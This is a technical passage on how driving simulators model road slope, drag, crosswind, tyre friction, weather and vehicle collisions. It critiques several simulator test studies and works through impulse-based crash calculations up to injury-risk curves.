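The component of gravity along the slope acts at the centre of mass, so it produces no yaw moment. On a downhill slope of 5%, which drops 5 m over 100 m, it pulls the ego vehicle forwards with 735 N. The brakes have to overcome this pull, so the greatest deceleration on the wet road falls from 4.9 to 4.4 m/s². The speed at contact is then √(400 − 2 × 4.4 × 35), or about 9.6 m/s.

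A 5% downhill slope has almost the same effect as lowering the friction coefficient by 0.05. The lowest coefficient at which the ego vehicle stops in time rises from 0.58 to 0.63. On the dry road, the slope adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance, and the ego vehicle still passes the test easily. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the same slope cancels half the braking, and a 10% slope cancels all of it.

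The slope also affects load transfer. A car parked facing down the 5% slope carries about 150 N more on its front axle than on level ground. The earlier formula, m a h / l, gives zero load transfer here because the car's deceleration is zero. The simulator should use the total braking force of the tyres in place of m a.

A banked road tilts sideways, so gravity pulls the car towards the lower edge. If b is the sideways gradient, positive when the road tilts towards the inside of the bend, the greatest cornering acceleration is:

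v² / R = g (μ + b) / (1 − μ b)

At 20 m/s on the wet road, the tightest bend the vehicle can take has a radius of 82 m if the road is level. A 5% bank towards the inside of the bend reduces this to 72 m, and a 5% bank towards the outside increases it to 93 m.

None of this happens if the simulated road is flat. Zhu and colleagues set all heights in their road maps to zero, which also puts bridges at the same height as the roads they cross. By contrast, CARLA 0.10.0 gave the roads in one of its towns a realistic camber (the sideways tilt that drains rainwater), with occasional potholes and speed bumps that affect the car's motion.

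### Rolling resistance and drag

A rolling tyre flexes and loses energy, which slows the car with a force of roughly

F = Cr m g

For a car tyre on asphalt, the coefficient Cr is about 0.01. The ego vehicle therefore has a rolling resistance of about 147 N, enough to decelerate it at 0.1 m/s².

In an emergency stop, a simulator should not add rolling resistance to full braking, because both forces act through the same patch of rubber and friction limits their total. Adding rolling resistance separately gives the car slightly more grip on the wet road than the friction coefficient allows, and reduces the impact speed from 7.5 to 7.1 m/s.

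Air drag does add to the braking, because it pushes on the body and not on the tyres:

F = ½ ρ Cd A v²

Here ρ is the air density, Cd the drag coefficient, A the car's frontal area and v its speed relative to the air. With a density of 1.2 kg/m³, a drag coefficient of 0.3 and a frontal area of 2.2 m², drag at 20 m/s is 158 N. This decelerates the car at about 0.1 m/s², and less as the speed drops. Over the stop on the wet road, drag lowers the impact speed by 0.3 m/s.

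Scenario files can describe the air in more detail than is needed to calculate drag. ASAM's *8.11 Environment actions* describes how testers can set the air's temperature, pressure and humidity in a scenario standard from that industry body. Air at −10 °C is about 17% denser than air at 35 °C, but this changes the ego vehicle's deceleration by less than 0.02 m/s². Temperature affects the vehicle far more through the road surface, since ice near its melting point is usually much slipperier than very cold ice.

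A simulator's "drag" setting can be a general damping rate rather than a model of air drag. *AutoDRIVE Simulator* (Samak and Samak, 2020) models a 1:14 scale car in the Unity game engine and lists its drag as 0.1 newtons. Unity treats this number as a damping rate, which removes about a tenth of the car's velocity every second. At 20 m/s, the same setting would slow the ego vehicle by 2 m/s², about twenty times the deceleration from real air drag.

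### Crosswind

The side force from the air has the same form as drag:

F = ½ ρ Cs A vair²

The coefficient Cs depends on the shape of the body and on the angle at which the air meets it, so engineers normally need wind-tunnel data for the particular car. The force acts at the centre of pressure. On most cars this lies ahead of the centre of mass, so a crosswind pushes the nose away from the wind. The yaw moment is F × d, where d is the distance between the two points.

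Suppose the hatchback that Ge and colleagues modelled drives at 20 m/s into a steady crosswind of 15 m/s. The air reaches the car at 25 m/s, from 37° to one side of straight ahead. With an illustrative side-force coefficient of 1.2 and a frontal area of 2.2 m², the side force is 990 N. If it acts 0.4 m ahead of the centre of mass, the yaw moment is about 400 N m. The table shows how far the car drifts in each model in two seconds if the steering stays straight.

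| Model | Sideways drift after 2 s |
|---|---|
| Kinematic single-track | None |
| Dynamic single-track, force at the centre of mass | 0.3 m |
| Dynamic single-track, force 0.4 m further forward | 0.8 m |
| Point mass | 1.4 m |

The point mass drifts furthest because it has no tyres to resist the wind. The two middle rows differ only in where the force acts. Most of the car's drift comes from its rotation, so a simulator that applies the wind at the centre of mass leaves out more than half of the drift.

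Turning the front wheels by only about 0.2° holds the hatchback straight, and an ADS should find this angle quickly if the wind is steady. A gust is a harder test. When a car comes out from behind a bridge pier, the wind reaches the nose before the tail, so the yaw moment can peak before the side force does. A simulator that applies the full force to the whole car at once misses that peak.

### Friction maps and patches

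The simplest road model uses one friction coefficient for the whole road. A friction map stores a coefficient for each location, and the simulator looks up the value under each wheel at every step.

A short slippery patch can matter as much as a slope. If 4 m of the wet road in the braking example is ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the impact speed rises from 7.5 to 9.4 m/s. In the point-mass calculation, the position of the ice along the braking distance makes no difference, because the ice reduces the energy removed by braking by the same amount wherever it lies. In a multi-body model, the front wheels reach the ice first, and the balance between the axles changes twice as the car crosses it.

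The time step limits how small a patch of ice a simulator can reliably detect. At 20 m/s, a car moves 5 m in a 0.25 s step, so a simulator that reads the map once per step can miss a patch shorter than 5 m.

CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* describes how to add patches of different friction as invisible boxes. The tester sets the size of each box and a single friction value for the wheels of vehicles inside it. According to *FrictionTrigger.h*, part of the simulator's 2026 code, CARLA stores each vehicle's friction values when it enters the box and restores them when it leaves. As with CARLA's other wheel settings, the tester should brake in the box to check how much grip the value gives.

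Zhu and colleagues use the same friction coefficient for every wheel in a simulated world, so a car cannot drive from a dry stretch of road onto a wet one.

### Water and ice

A tyre on a wet road must push the water aside before the rubber can touch the surface, and it has less time to do so at higher speeds. In aquaplaning, water pressure supports the tyre and almost no grip remains. An old rule from NASA's work on aircraft tyres puts the aquaplaning speed in km/h at about 6.35√p, where p is the tyre pressure in kilopascals. At a typical car tyre pressure of 220 kPa, this gives 94 km/h. The rule assumes water deep enough to flood the tread, and a worn tyre can lose contact at a lower speed than a new one.

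Zhu and colleagues calculate the friction coefficient from the type of road surface and the depth of the water film. Their simulator uses 1.1 for dry asphalt and 0.86 for the same asphalt under half a millimetre of water. On stone mastic asphalt, another common surface, a film of 1 mm or more removes practically all grip at 50 km/h, and the simulator uses 0.001. That is a hundredth of the coefficient for ice in the example above, at little more than half the speed in NASA's rule. Zhu and colleagues describe their friction values as physically motivated rather than validated and have not compared them with measured braking, so the hard-rain setting is best treated as a road with no grip.

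They also calculate the coefficient once, for a speed of 50 km/h, and keep it for the whole run. On a real wet road, grip improves as a car slows down. Suppose the coefficient in the braking example is 0.4 at 20 m/s and rises evenly as the car slows, reaching 0.6 at a standstill. The ego vehicle then hits the standing car at 9.8 m/s. A fixed coefficient of 0.4 gives 11.2 m/s, and a fixed 0.5, the average, gives 7.5 m/s. The average underestimates the impact speed because the car covers most of the distance at high speed, when it has the least grip.

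The same equation can model ice with a low friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.1, the ego vehicle needs 204 m to stop and is still travelling at 18.2 m/s when it reaches the standing car. The coefficient is difficult to choose. On the wet road, a 10% error in grip changed the impact speed by 2 m/s, and the grip of a real icy road is usually uncertain by much more than 10%.

### Different grip on the left and right

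In winter, the edge of a road may be icy while the middle is only wet. Suppose the ego vehicle's left wheels have a coefficient of 0.5 and its right wheels 0.1, and all four brake at their limit. Each side carries half the weight, 7,360 N, so the left tyres brake with 3,680 N and the right tyres with 740 N. Each force acts half a track width, 0.775 m, from the car's centre line. The yaw moment is:

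M = (3,680 − 740) × 0.775 ≈ 2,280 N m

This moment is almost six times the one from the crosswind, and it turns the car to the left, towards the side with more grip. With a yaw inertia of 2,400 kg m², the car would turn by about 7° in the first half second if nothing resisted the moment. The tyres can resist very little because braking at the limit uses up their grip.

A single-track model has to use one friction coefficient for both sides of the car, and the obvious choice is the average, 0.3. The car then slows at 2.9 m/s², as before, and hits the standing car at the same 13.9 m/s. But it stays straight because the model leaves out the yaw moment, and a test that measures only stopping distance would not reveal this. An engineer can calculate the yaw moment separately and add it to a dynamic single-track model, while a multi-body model produces it automatically.

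Many antilock systems limit the brake pressure at both rear wheels to what the more slippery side can take. In this example, this reduces the yaw moment to about 1,360 N m and leaves the left rear tyre with grip to hold the car straight. It also reduces the deceleration to 2.1 m/s² and raises the impact speed to 15.8 m/s. Without this logic, a simulated ego vehicle would brake harder and spin more easily than the real one.

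CARLA lets a tester set the friction of each wheel. The example in CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* gives the four wheels values of 4.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Separate values are enough to simulate a straight stop with uneven grip. However, they stay with the wheels, so the right wheels remain slippery even if the ADS steers off the ice towards the wet middle of the road. To tie the ice to a place on the road, the test script would have to update each wheel's friction from its position.

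### Weather in the picture and weather in the physics

A simulator can make a road look wet without making it slippery, as CARLA long did. According to CARLA's *Python API reference* for an older version, the weather settings affect only the colour camera, not the vehicles' physics or the other sensors. The wind setting bends the rain and moves the leaves on the trees, but does not push the cars. More rain does not create puddles in the image unless the tester also raises a separate setting.

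The manual for monoDrive, another driving simulator, describes rain that appears in the image, makes the road look wet and weakens the lidar signal. This rain affects one more sensor than CARLA's old rain did, but the descriptions of these settings do not mention tyre grip.

A tester with a newer version of either program can check whether rain reduces friction by making the car brake hard from the same speed in two runs, one with no rain and one with the most rain the simulator offers. If the stopping distances match, the rain is only visual, and the tester has to lower the friction separately.

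Some simulated weather cannot affect the car's motion. *SCOPE* (2024), a synthetic sensor dataset whose subtitle describes its weather as "physical-correct", adds rain and fog to camera images and lidar data from drives already recorded in CARLA. "Physical-correct" here refers to the physics of light and lasers. This is a sensible way to test perception software, since such tests don't need a tyre model.

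A test's name can suggest conditions that its settings don't simulate. *A Novel MLLM-based Approach for Autonomous Driving in Different Weather Conditions* (2024) defines a "storm" by setting CARLA's rain and wind to their maximum of 100. If the older manual's description applies, those settings alone don't reduce the tyres' grip or apply any wind force to the car. An ADS could then pass the storm test through good perception, which could create false confidence in its braking.

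A simulator can also give the driving program more information than a real ADS would have. In the simulator of Zhu and colleagues, water reduces grip, and the driving program receives the water depth and road surface type as numbers. A real ADS has to estimate both from its sensors, or detect the lack of grip when it brakes.

### Tests on slippery roads

*VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a driving system that uses a vision-language model to adapt its safety margins to the conditions. The tests, which run in CARLA, vary grip and visibility separately, then together. In the first 18 scenarios, the car drives with no vehicle ahead on dry, wet and snowy roads, with friction coefficients of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. It drives one route at 40, 50 and 60 km/h and another at 70, 80 and 90 km/h. The next 30 scenarios change only the visibility while the car follows another. In the last group, both grip and visibility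 get worse, and the vehicle ahead brakes hard to a stop. CARLA has no snow-covered road, so the testers laid a snow texture over the surface and lowered the tyre friction to match.

Snow is a severe test at these speeds, since a car travelling at 90 km/h needs at least 159 m to stop on it, compared with at least 40 m on the dry road. The first group changes only the road surface, so a tester can trace a failure there to grip. The last group is more realistic but harder to interpret, because its wet road comes with heavy rain at night and its snow with a clear, brightly lit night. Grip is uniform across each surface, so these scenarios do not test how a system reacts when grip changes suddenly.

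Zhu and colleagues tested whether training on wet roads helps a driving program. They trained one program partly in wet worlds, with water depth and surface type as inputs, and another only in dry worlds. Both programs then drove 624 cars on road layouts that were not in their training.

| Road | Program | Reached the goal | Collided | Mean peak braking need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 1.1 | Wet training | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 m/s² |
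| Dry, 1.1 | Dry training only | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 m/s² |
| Wet, 0.86 | Wet training | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 m/s² |
| Wet, 0.86 | Dry training only | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 m/s² |

Zhu and colleagues report that training on wet roads made no difference to how many cars reached their goals. They do see a benefit in the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting a neighbour, and suggest that the program learned to brake more gently on wet roads.

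That reading is doubtful. The braking need is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap, so it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Two cars closing at 2 m/s with 5 cm between them would need 40 m/s² of braking, more than three times what any of these tyres could provide. A few near-collisions can therefore dominate the average, and cars in this test also kept driving after a collision. The program with wet training already scored better on the dry road. Most importantly, the "wet" road has about as much grip as the dry road in the braking example, so the experiment is weak evidence about driving on a slippery road.

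Low grip can also cause failures in software that doesn't calculate tyre forces. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, studied a simple controller that locks a car's doors whenever its wheels turn. The design assumes that a moving car has turning wheels. After identifying this assumption as a weak point through logical analysis, the researchers used CARLA to look for conditions that break it. When the friction coefficient dropped from 1.0 to 0.5 or less, the car skidded with its wheels stopped, and the controller would have unlocked the doors.

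The study was a proof of concept and did not involve an ADS, but the same fault could affect an ADS that estimates its speed from its wheels. The locked front wheel in the earlier example would give a speed of zero while the car was still moving at almost 19 m/s. A kinematic model cannot expose this fault on any surface, because its wheels always roll without slipping.

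## Detecting a collision and computing its outcome

A simulator handles a collision in two stages. Collision detection checks whether two shapes touch, and where. Collision response then calculates how the vehicles move and turn afterwards. Detection is enough for a test that fails any run in which vehicles touch, but a tester who wants to know how severe the crash was or what the vehicles did next also needs collision response.

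### Footprints and coarse filtering

A simulator has to give vehicles shapes to detect collisions, because two moving points almost never occupy the same place at the same time. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, point out that the time to collision between two points is infinite in many intersection scenes, even when the vehicles' paths cross. Driving simulators therefore give each vehicle a footprint, the area it covers seen from above, which is usually a rectangle with the vehicle's length, width and heading. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), which adds virtual road users to a real car's drive, counts any overlap between such rectangles as a collision.

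A rectangular vehicle outline includes the empty space around a bumper's rounded corners, so a simulator can detect a collision when real cars would pass a few centimetres apart. The outline usually leaves out the mirrors, so the simulator can also miss contact with them.

A scene with 100 vehicles has 4,950 pairs, and most of them are far apart, so checking every pair exactly would waste time. *Controlling Automated Vehicles on Large Lane-free Roundabouts (Extended Version)* (2023) first compares the distance between two vehicles with a threshold beyond which they cannot touch. For two cars that are each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the threshold for the distance between their centres is 4.85 m, the length of one car's diagonal.

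The exact check in that study looks for a corner of one vehicle inside the other, so it misses a collision when the two rectangles cross like a plus sign. Suppose the ego vehicle drives into the side of a car standing across its lane, and at the next check its front is 3 m past the car's near side. The ego vehicle's front corners are then beyond the car, its rear corners have not reached it, and the car's corners stick out on either side of the ego vehicle. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) addresses this weakness by linking successive time steps. If the vehicles were apart at the last check and move only a short way between checks, a corner cannot pass through the other vehicle without being detected.

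### The separating-axis test

The separating-axis test handles crossed rectangles correctly. If two rectangles are apart, a line parallel to one of their sides fits between them. To check for this, the test projects both rectangles onto a line perpendicular to one edge. If there is a gap between the projections, the rectangles are apart and the test stops. If no edge of either rectangle produces a gap, the rectangles overlap. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses the test to teach a driving program which paths would hit other cars.

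Two rectangles need only four directions, one along and one across each vehicle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives the calculation. Half the length of a vehicle's shadow in direction a is:

ρ = L |a · eL| + W |a · eW|

L and W are half the vehicle's length and half its width, and eL and eW are the directions along and across it. The dot product of two directions is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap of the two shadows is then:

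h = ρ1 + ρ2 − |a · (c1 − c2)|

where c1 and c2 are the vehicles' centres. A negative h means a gap.

Suppose the ego vehicle is swerving left past the standing car, and both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. The ego vehicle points 30° to the left of the lane, and its centre is 3 m behind and 2 m to the left of the standing car's centre.

| Direction | ρ1 + ρ2 | Distance between centres | Result |
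|---|---|---|---|
| Along the standing car | 4.65 m | 3.00 m | Overlap of 1.65 m |
| Across the standing car | 2.80 m | 2.00 m | Overlap of 0.80 m |
| Along the ego vehicle | 4.65 m | 1.60 m | Overlap of 3.05 m |
| Across the ego vehicle | 2.80 m | 3.23 m | Gap of 0.43 m |

The last direction proves that the cars are apart. A simulator that drew a box parallel to the lane around each car would check only the first two directions and register a collision that did not happen.

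### Contacts that fall between time steps

Even an exact test can miss a contact if the simulator runs it too rarely. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a simulator in which a person drives among automated vehicles, checks for overlap once per control cycle and uses only the vehicles' current positions. At 20 m/s with a time step of 0.15 s, a car moves 3 m between checks.

A jump of this size cannot cause the simulator to miss a rear-end collision, because the ego vehicle would have to move 9 m between checks, the combined length of both cars, to pass through the standing one. But the simulator may detect the collision late. At the wet-road impact speed of 7.5 m/s, the ego vehicle could be about a metre inside the standing car by the next check. It would also have braked for up to 0.15 s after contact, which lowers the recorded impact speed by up to 0.7 m/s.

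Crossing collisions are easier to miss. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, both at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle's front reaches the other car's side when only the last metre of that car is still in the way. On a real road this would be a violent crash. In the simulator, the cars' rectangles pass through each other unless a check detects the overlap, which lasts only 0.05 s. If the simulator checks every 0.15 s, it has a one-in-three chance of detecting the collision. Otherwise, the run continues and the ADS may pass the test.

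A shorter time step reduces the risk, as does Li and colleagues' method of sweeping the outlines. A sweep has to track time as well as space, because the areas the two cars swept could overlap even if the other car had cleared the junction just before the ego vehicle arrived.

Continuous collision detection avoids both errors by calculating the first moment of contact within the step. Event-driven simulators organise the whole calculation around such moments. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that this approach can be more accurate but usually takes much more computing. Most robotics simulators therefore advance in fixed steps.

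### Collisions that CARLA did not report

Software faults can also cause a simulator to miss a collision. In *ICSFuzz*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found 473 collisions that CARLA 0.9.13 failed to report. They started from crashes that CARLA did detect, such as a car running into a slower one, and changed the angle, speed and distance in small steps. After each run, they compared the output of CARLA's collision detector with their own check, which tested whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two road users overlapped. In one case, a car's corner hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over, but CARLA did not report a collision.

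The search took 36 hours and found ten types of missed collision. An existing test tool, which starts from runs without a collision, found only 12 cases in the same time with the same check. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases.

The search was designed to find such faults, so the count of 473 does not measure how often an ordinary test would miss a crash. Versions of CARLA with a different physics engine may also behave differently. Testers can guard against missed collisions with little extra work by running their own overlap test alongside the built-in detector. This second test will sometimes count a near miss as a hit, because a box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space, but an engineer can replay those runs to check.

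### The impulse model

After the simulator detects a contact, it calculates the outcome. A common method calculates only the impulse, which is the force summed over the time it acts and equals the change in momentum. This method does not model how the force rises and falls during the crash.

*Evaluation of a momentum based impact model*, by Kolk, Tomasch and colleagues, uses a momentum-based model of car crashes that goes back to work by Kudlich and Slibar in the 1960s. The model assumes that the cars exchange the whole impulse at one point and in an instant, without moving or changing shape during the exchange. It also ignores the tyres and vertical motion.

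Ignoring the tyre forces is reasonable in a hard crash but less so in a gentle one. If the contact lasts 0.1 s, full braking on the wet road slows the ego vehicle by another 0.5 m/s, which is not small compared with the speed change from a bump at 2 m/s.

The model uses two axes through the point of impact. The tangential axis t runs along the contact plane, the surface on which the cars could slide past each other. The normal axis n is at right angles to it, a quarter turn to the left. N and T are the normal and tangential parts of the impulse on car 1, and car 2 receives the opposite impulse. With a prime (′) for values after the crash, the momentum balances are:

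m1 (v1n′ − v1n) = N

m1 (v1t′ − v1t) = T

m2 (v2n′ − v2n) = −N

m2 (v2t′ − v2t) = −T

An impulse that misses the centre of mass also turns the car. If t1 and n1 are the coordinates of the impact point measured from car 1's centre of mass, and t2 and n2 those measured from car 2's, the angular momentum balances are:

I1 (ω1′ − ω1) = t1 N − n1 T

I2 (ω2′ − ω2) = −t2 N + n2 T

Here I is a car's yaw inertia and ω is its yaw rate. These six equations contain eight unknowns: the six velocities after the crash and the two components of the impulse. The two missing equations have to describe what happens at the contact.

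### Compression, restitution and sliding

The relevant velocity at the contact is that of the two touching surfaces, which includes each car's rotation. Let un and ut be the velocity of car 1's surface relative to car 2's at the impact point. Combining the six balances gives:

un′ = un + B N − C T

ut′ = ut + A T − C N

A, B and C depend only on the cars and the position of the impact point:

A = 1/m1 + 1/m2 + n1²/I1 + n2²/I2

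B = 1/m1 + 1/m2 + t1²/I1 + t2²/I2

C = t1 n1/I1 + t2 n2/I2

The model divides the crash into two phases. During compression, the cars press into each other until their surfaces stop approaching. During restitution, they spring back slightly and separate. In a full impact, the surfaces also stop sliding by the end of compression, so both relative velocities are zero at that moment. Solving the two equations for the compression impulse gives:

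Nc = −(A un + C ut) / (A B − C²)

Tc = −(B ut + C un) / (A B − C²)

The coefficient of restitution ε is the restitution impulse divided by the compression impulse, so the total impulse is the compression impulse multiplied by (1 + ε). The coefficient is 0 if the cars do not rebound and 1 if they rebound fully.

In a sliding impact, such as a sideswipe, friction between the cars is too weak to stop the sliding. The program detects this by comparing Tc with μ Nc, where μ is now the friction coefficient between the two car bodies, not that of the road. If Tc is larger, the program sets the tangential impulse to μ times the normal impulse, in the direction that opposes the sliding. It then recalculates Nc so that the surfaces stop approaching each other.

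### The crash in the braking example

On the wet road, the 1,500 kg ego vehicle hits the 2,000 kg standing car at 7.5 m/s. If the cars are exactly in line, nothing makes them turn or slide, so t1, t2, C and T are all zero. The size of the impulse is then:

N = (1 + ε) × m1 m2 / (m1 + m2) × closing speed

*Evaluation of a momentum based impact model in frontal car collisions* (Smit, Tomasch and colleagues) gives 0.1 as the usual default for ε in car accidents. This makes the impulse 1.1 × 857 × 7.5, or about 7,070 N s. Dividing the impulse by a car's mass gives that car's delta-v, its change in velocity during the crash.

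| | Speed before | Speed after | Delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 7.5 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| Standing car | 0 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |

The two cars' delta-vs are inversely proportional to their masses, so the lighter car has the larger one. If the ego vehicle hit a 20,000 kg lorry at the same speed, its delta-v would be 7.7 m/s and the lorry's 0.6 m/s.

The ego vehicle's delta-v also depends on ε. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (Astarita and Giofré, 2019) cites values of about 0.4 for gentle bumper-to-bumper contacts and about 0.1 for faster crashes that deform the body. With 0.4, the delta-v would be 6.0 m/s, 27% higher than with 0.1. The paper also reports that an early US reconstruction program, CRASH, assumed no rebound, and that this was later identified as one reason it underestimated speeds by 10% to 30%.

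### An off-centre hit

Now suppose that the ego vehicle has begun to steer left and strikes the standing car with only the right half of its front. To keep the sums simple, we assume that it is still travelling straight ahead. The impact point is 0.45 m to the right of the ego vehicle's centre line and 0.45 m to the left of the standing car's. The yaw inertia is 2,400 kg m² for the ego vehicle and 3,200 kg m² for the standing car. Each centre of mass is 2.25 m from the impact point, measured along the road.

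| Type of hit | Ego vehicle's delta-v | Standing car's delta-v | Ego vehicle's yaw rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 4.7 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 0°/s |
| Off-centre, full impact | 4.6 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 18°/s to the right |
| Off-centre, no friction between the cars | 4.2 m/s | 3.1 m/s | 67°/s to the right |

The push on the ego vehicle's right front corner turns it to the right. In a full impact, the surfaces grip each other, which prevents most of this rotation. Without friction, the ego vehicle spins almost four times as fast, but its delta-v is only 9% lower. An error in the contact friction can therefore have little effect on the calculated severity but a large effect on where the vehicle ends up.

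After the impact, the simulator returns the new velocities to the vehicle model, whose tyres then slow the spin. A kinematic single-track model cannot turn without steering, so the simulator would have to discard the spin or switch to a dynamic model.

*Algebraic Solution To The Planar Rigid Body Impact Problem* gives another closed-form solution for two-dimensional impacts with friction. It defines restitution in terms of energy instead of impulse, which keeps the calculated motion consistent with the available energy.

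### Placing the impact point

The equations require an impact point and a contact plane. According to *Inter-Vehicular Sliding Friction and Crush Energy Losses in Impulse Momentum Planar Collision* (Carpenter and Welcher, 2019), the user must supply estimates of both. An investigator reconstructing a real accident can infer them from the damage and from where the cars came to rest. A simulated crash has neither kind of evidence, so the program needs a rule for choosing the point and the plane.

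Kolk and colleagues determine the impact point and contact plane geometrically. After first contact, the simulation moves the two rectangles into each other for 30 ms. The impact point is the centre of the overlapping area, and the contact plane is parallel to the line joining the two points where the outlines cross. In the braking example, the overlap would be about 22 cm deep.

Kolk and colleagues tested their model on 32 real junction accidents from an Austrian database. In every case, its results matched those of PC-Crash, a widely used accident reconstruction program, to within a few decimal places. This shows that they programmed the equations correctly, but it does not test the equations against real crashes. They cite Steffan and Moser's *The Collision and Trajectory Models of PC-CRASH* as a source for their model. It describes a collision model that also works from momentum and restitution.

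In a second, more informative test, Kolk and colleagues used the geometric rule to recalculate delta-v for the 16 accidents in which an investigator had placed the impact point by hand.

| | Full impacts | Sliding impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accidents | 11 | 5 |
| Average shift of the impact point | 26 cm | 21 cm |
| Average change in delta-v | 2.1 km/h | 9.6 km/h |
| Largest change in delta-v | 11.2 km/h | 27 km/h |

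The results for sliding impacts changed far more, although the impact point moved slightly less. The orientation of the contact plane has no effect on the final result of a full impact, but it determines the direction of the impulse in a sliding impact, so an error in the plane changes the whole outcome. Five accidents are too few for a reliable average, but this mechanism explains why sliding impacts should change more.

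Kolk and colleagues then added a simulated emergency-braking system to the same accidents. It prevented 20 of the 32 crashes and lowered the average delta-v from 31.8 to 8.8 km/h, counting each prevented crash as zero. Most of that benefit does not depend on the impact model, because a prevented crash has no impact to calculate. The remaining crashes had an average delta-v of 22.9 km/h, so an error of 9.6 km/h would be substantial.

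Smit and colleagues repeated the comparison between reconstructions and forward simulations for 36 fatal frontal collisions. The simulations used the geometric rule and default settings. The two methods disagreed about whether the impact was full or sliding in 17 of the 36 collisions, and the simulations classified more collisions as sliding than the reconstructions did.

Where both methods found a full impact, the average delta-v was 51.4 km/h in the reconstructions and 50.5 km/h in the simulations. Where both found a sliding impact, the averages were 24.3 and 31.9 km/h. Smit and colleagues conclude that forward simulation works for full impacts but needs improvement for sliding ones.

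That conclusion is too favourable to the method. The close agreement excludes the 17 crashes in which the type of impact changed, and a tester simulating a new crash has no reconstruction to check the type against. Averages can also be similar when large errors in individual crashes cancel out. The reconstructions are themselves estimates, which investigators produce by adjusting the same kind of impact model until the simulated cars stop where the real ones did.

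### Comparison with staged crashes

Staged crashes provide a better test because engineers can measure the velocities before and after impact. Brach (1983), in *Impact Analysis of Two-Vehicle Collisions*, fitted an impulse model to 11 collisions that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, staged. For each crash, a program searched for the restitution and friction coefficients that brought the model closest to the measurements. The model fitted well overall, but errors of 10% in a car's change of velocity were not uncommon.

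For the ego vehicle in the braking example, an error of 10% would be about 0.5 m/s. A prediction would probably be less accurate than Brach's fit, because the program chose the coefficients to match a known result. Brach also found that crashes with similar geometry but different speeds did not always give similar coefficients, so a tester cannot assume that values from one staged crash apply to a faster or slower one.

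*The “IMPAC” Computer Program for Accident Reconstruction* (Woolley, 1985) compares another impact program, IMPAC, with 16 staged NHTSA crashes. For sideswipes, the user specifies a plane of slip and the speed at which the cars slide along it. A forward simulation would again need assumed values for both.

These studies support using impulse models for full impacts when the tester knows roughly where the cars touched. For sideswipes, the tester should vary the impact point, contact plane and friction, and report the range of results.

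### Contact solvers in game engines

Physics engines for games and robotics solve a more general problem, because they have to handle many contacts at once and objects that stay in contact. Beker and colleagues explain how a time-stepping engine does this. It first calculates the velocity vf that each contact point would have at the end of the step if nothing touched. It then looks for contact impulses p that change this to:

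v⁺ = vf + G p

The matrix G describes how an impulse at one contact changes the velocity at every contact. For a single contact between two cars seen from above, its entries are A, B and −C from the impulse model, so the mechanics are the same.

The engine computes impulses that satisfy the contact rules: surfaces can push but not pull, a contact that is opening exerts no force, and friction cannot exceed μ times the normal force. It does this at every step, while the tyres and gravity also act, so a simulated car can hit a barrier, scrape along it and come to rest against it. The one-off impulse calculation covers only the first impact.

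Physics engines use approximations to run faster. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation (2026)*, a review of simulated robot hands, notes that engines such as Bullet and PhysX replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon. This biases the friction force towards the polygon's corners, so it can point slightly the wrong way when a car slides.

Other engines let objects sink into each other a little and push them apart with a spring-like force. *Jade (2023)*, which describes an engine for rigid bodies, calls this penetration physically unrealistic. The objection is weaker for cars because their bodies do crush, but the penetration depth is realistic only if someone has matched the spring to a car.

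Both approaches need good values of restitution and friction. A tester can check the engine by repeating the centred crash in it with the same masses and speed. The two delta-v values should have a ratio of 4 to 3, apart from the small effect of the tyres. If their sizes differ much from 4.7 and 3.5 m/s, the engine is using a different restitution. The tester should measure each delta-v from just before first contact until the cars separate, because the engine may spread the crash over several steps.

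### Force and crush

A force-and-crush model calculates how long a crash lasts and how large the force becomes, which impulse models do not. It treats the front of a car as a spring that absorbs energy and only partly rebounds. BeamNG applies the same idea to thousands of separate beams in its soft-body cars.

Suppose the two cars in the centred crash together act like one spring with an illustrative stiffness of 500,000 N/m. They crush a total of 31 cm in 0.065 s, and the force peaks at about 155,000 N, which slows the ego vehicle at more than ten times the acceleration of gravity. Doubling the stiffness reduces the crush to 22 cm and raises the peak force to about 220,000 N. The delta-v stays the same if the restitution is the same, because momentum does not depend on stiffness.

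A force model therefore adds little if the tester needs only delta-v, but it is necessary for estimating damage or the forces on passengers. The model also needs short time steps, because a step of 0.15 s here would skip the whole compression phase. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts (2021)* makes the same point about stiff contacts in general.

Accident investigators have long combined the two approaches. *A Review of Impact Models for Vehicle Collision* (Brach and Brach, 1987) distinguishes methods that use only impulse, friction and restitution from methods that also estimate the lost energy from the shape of the crush. *Restitution Modeling for Crush Analysis Theory and Validation* (2006) adds rebound to the crush calculation, with constants for each vehicle, and analyses four vehicle-to-vehicle crash tests.

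### From delta-v to injury risk

Delta-v is useful because it correlates with injuries to the people in the car. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to US crashes from 2010 to 2015 for NHTSA. Each curve has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bD))

Here p is the probability that an occupant receives an injury of at least a given severity, and D is the delta-v in miles per hour. For serious or worse injuries in frontal crashes, a is −6.9774 and b is 0.1620.

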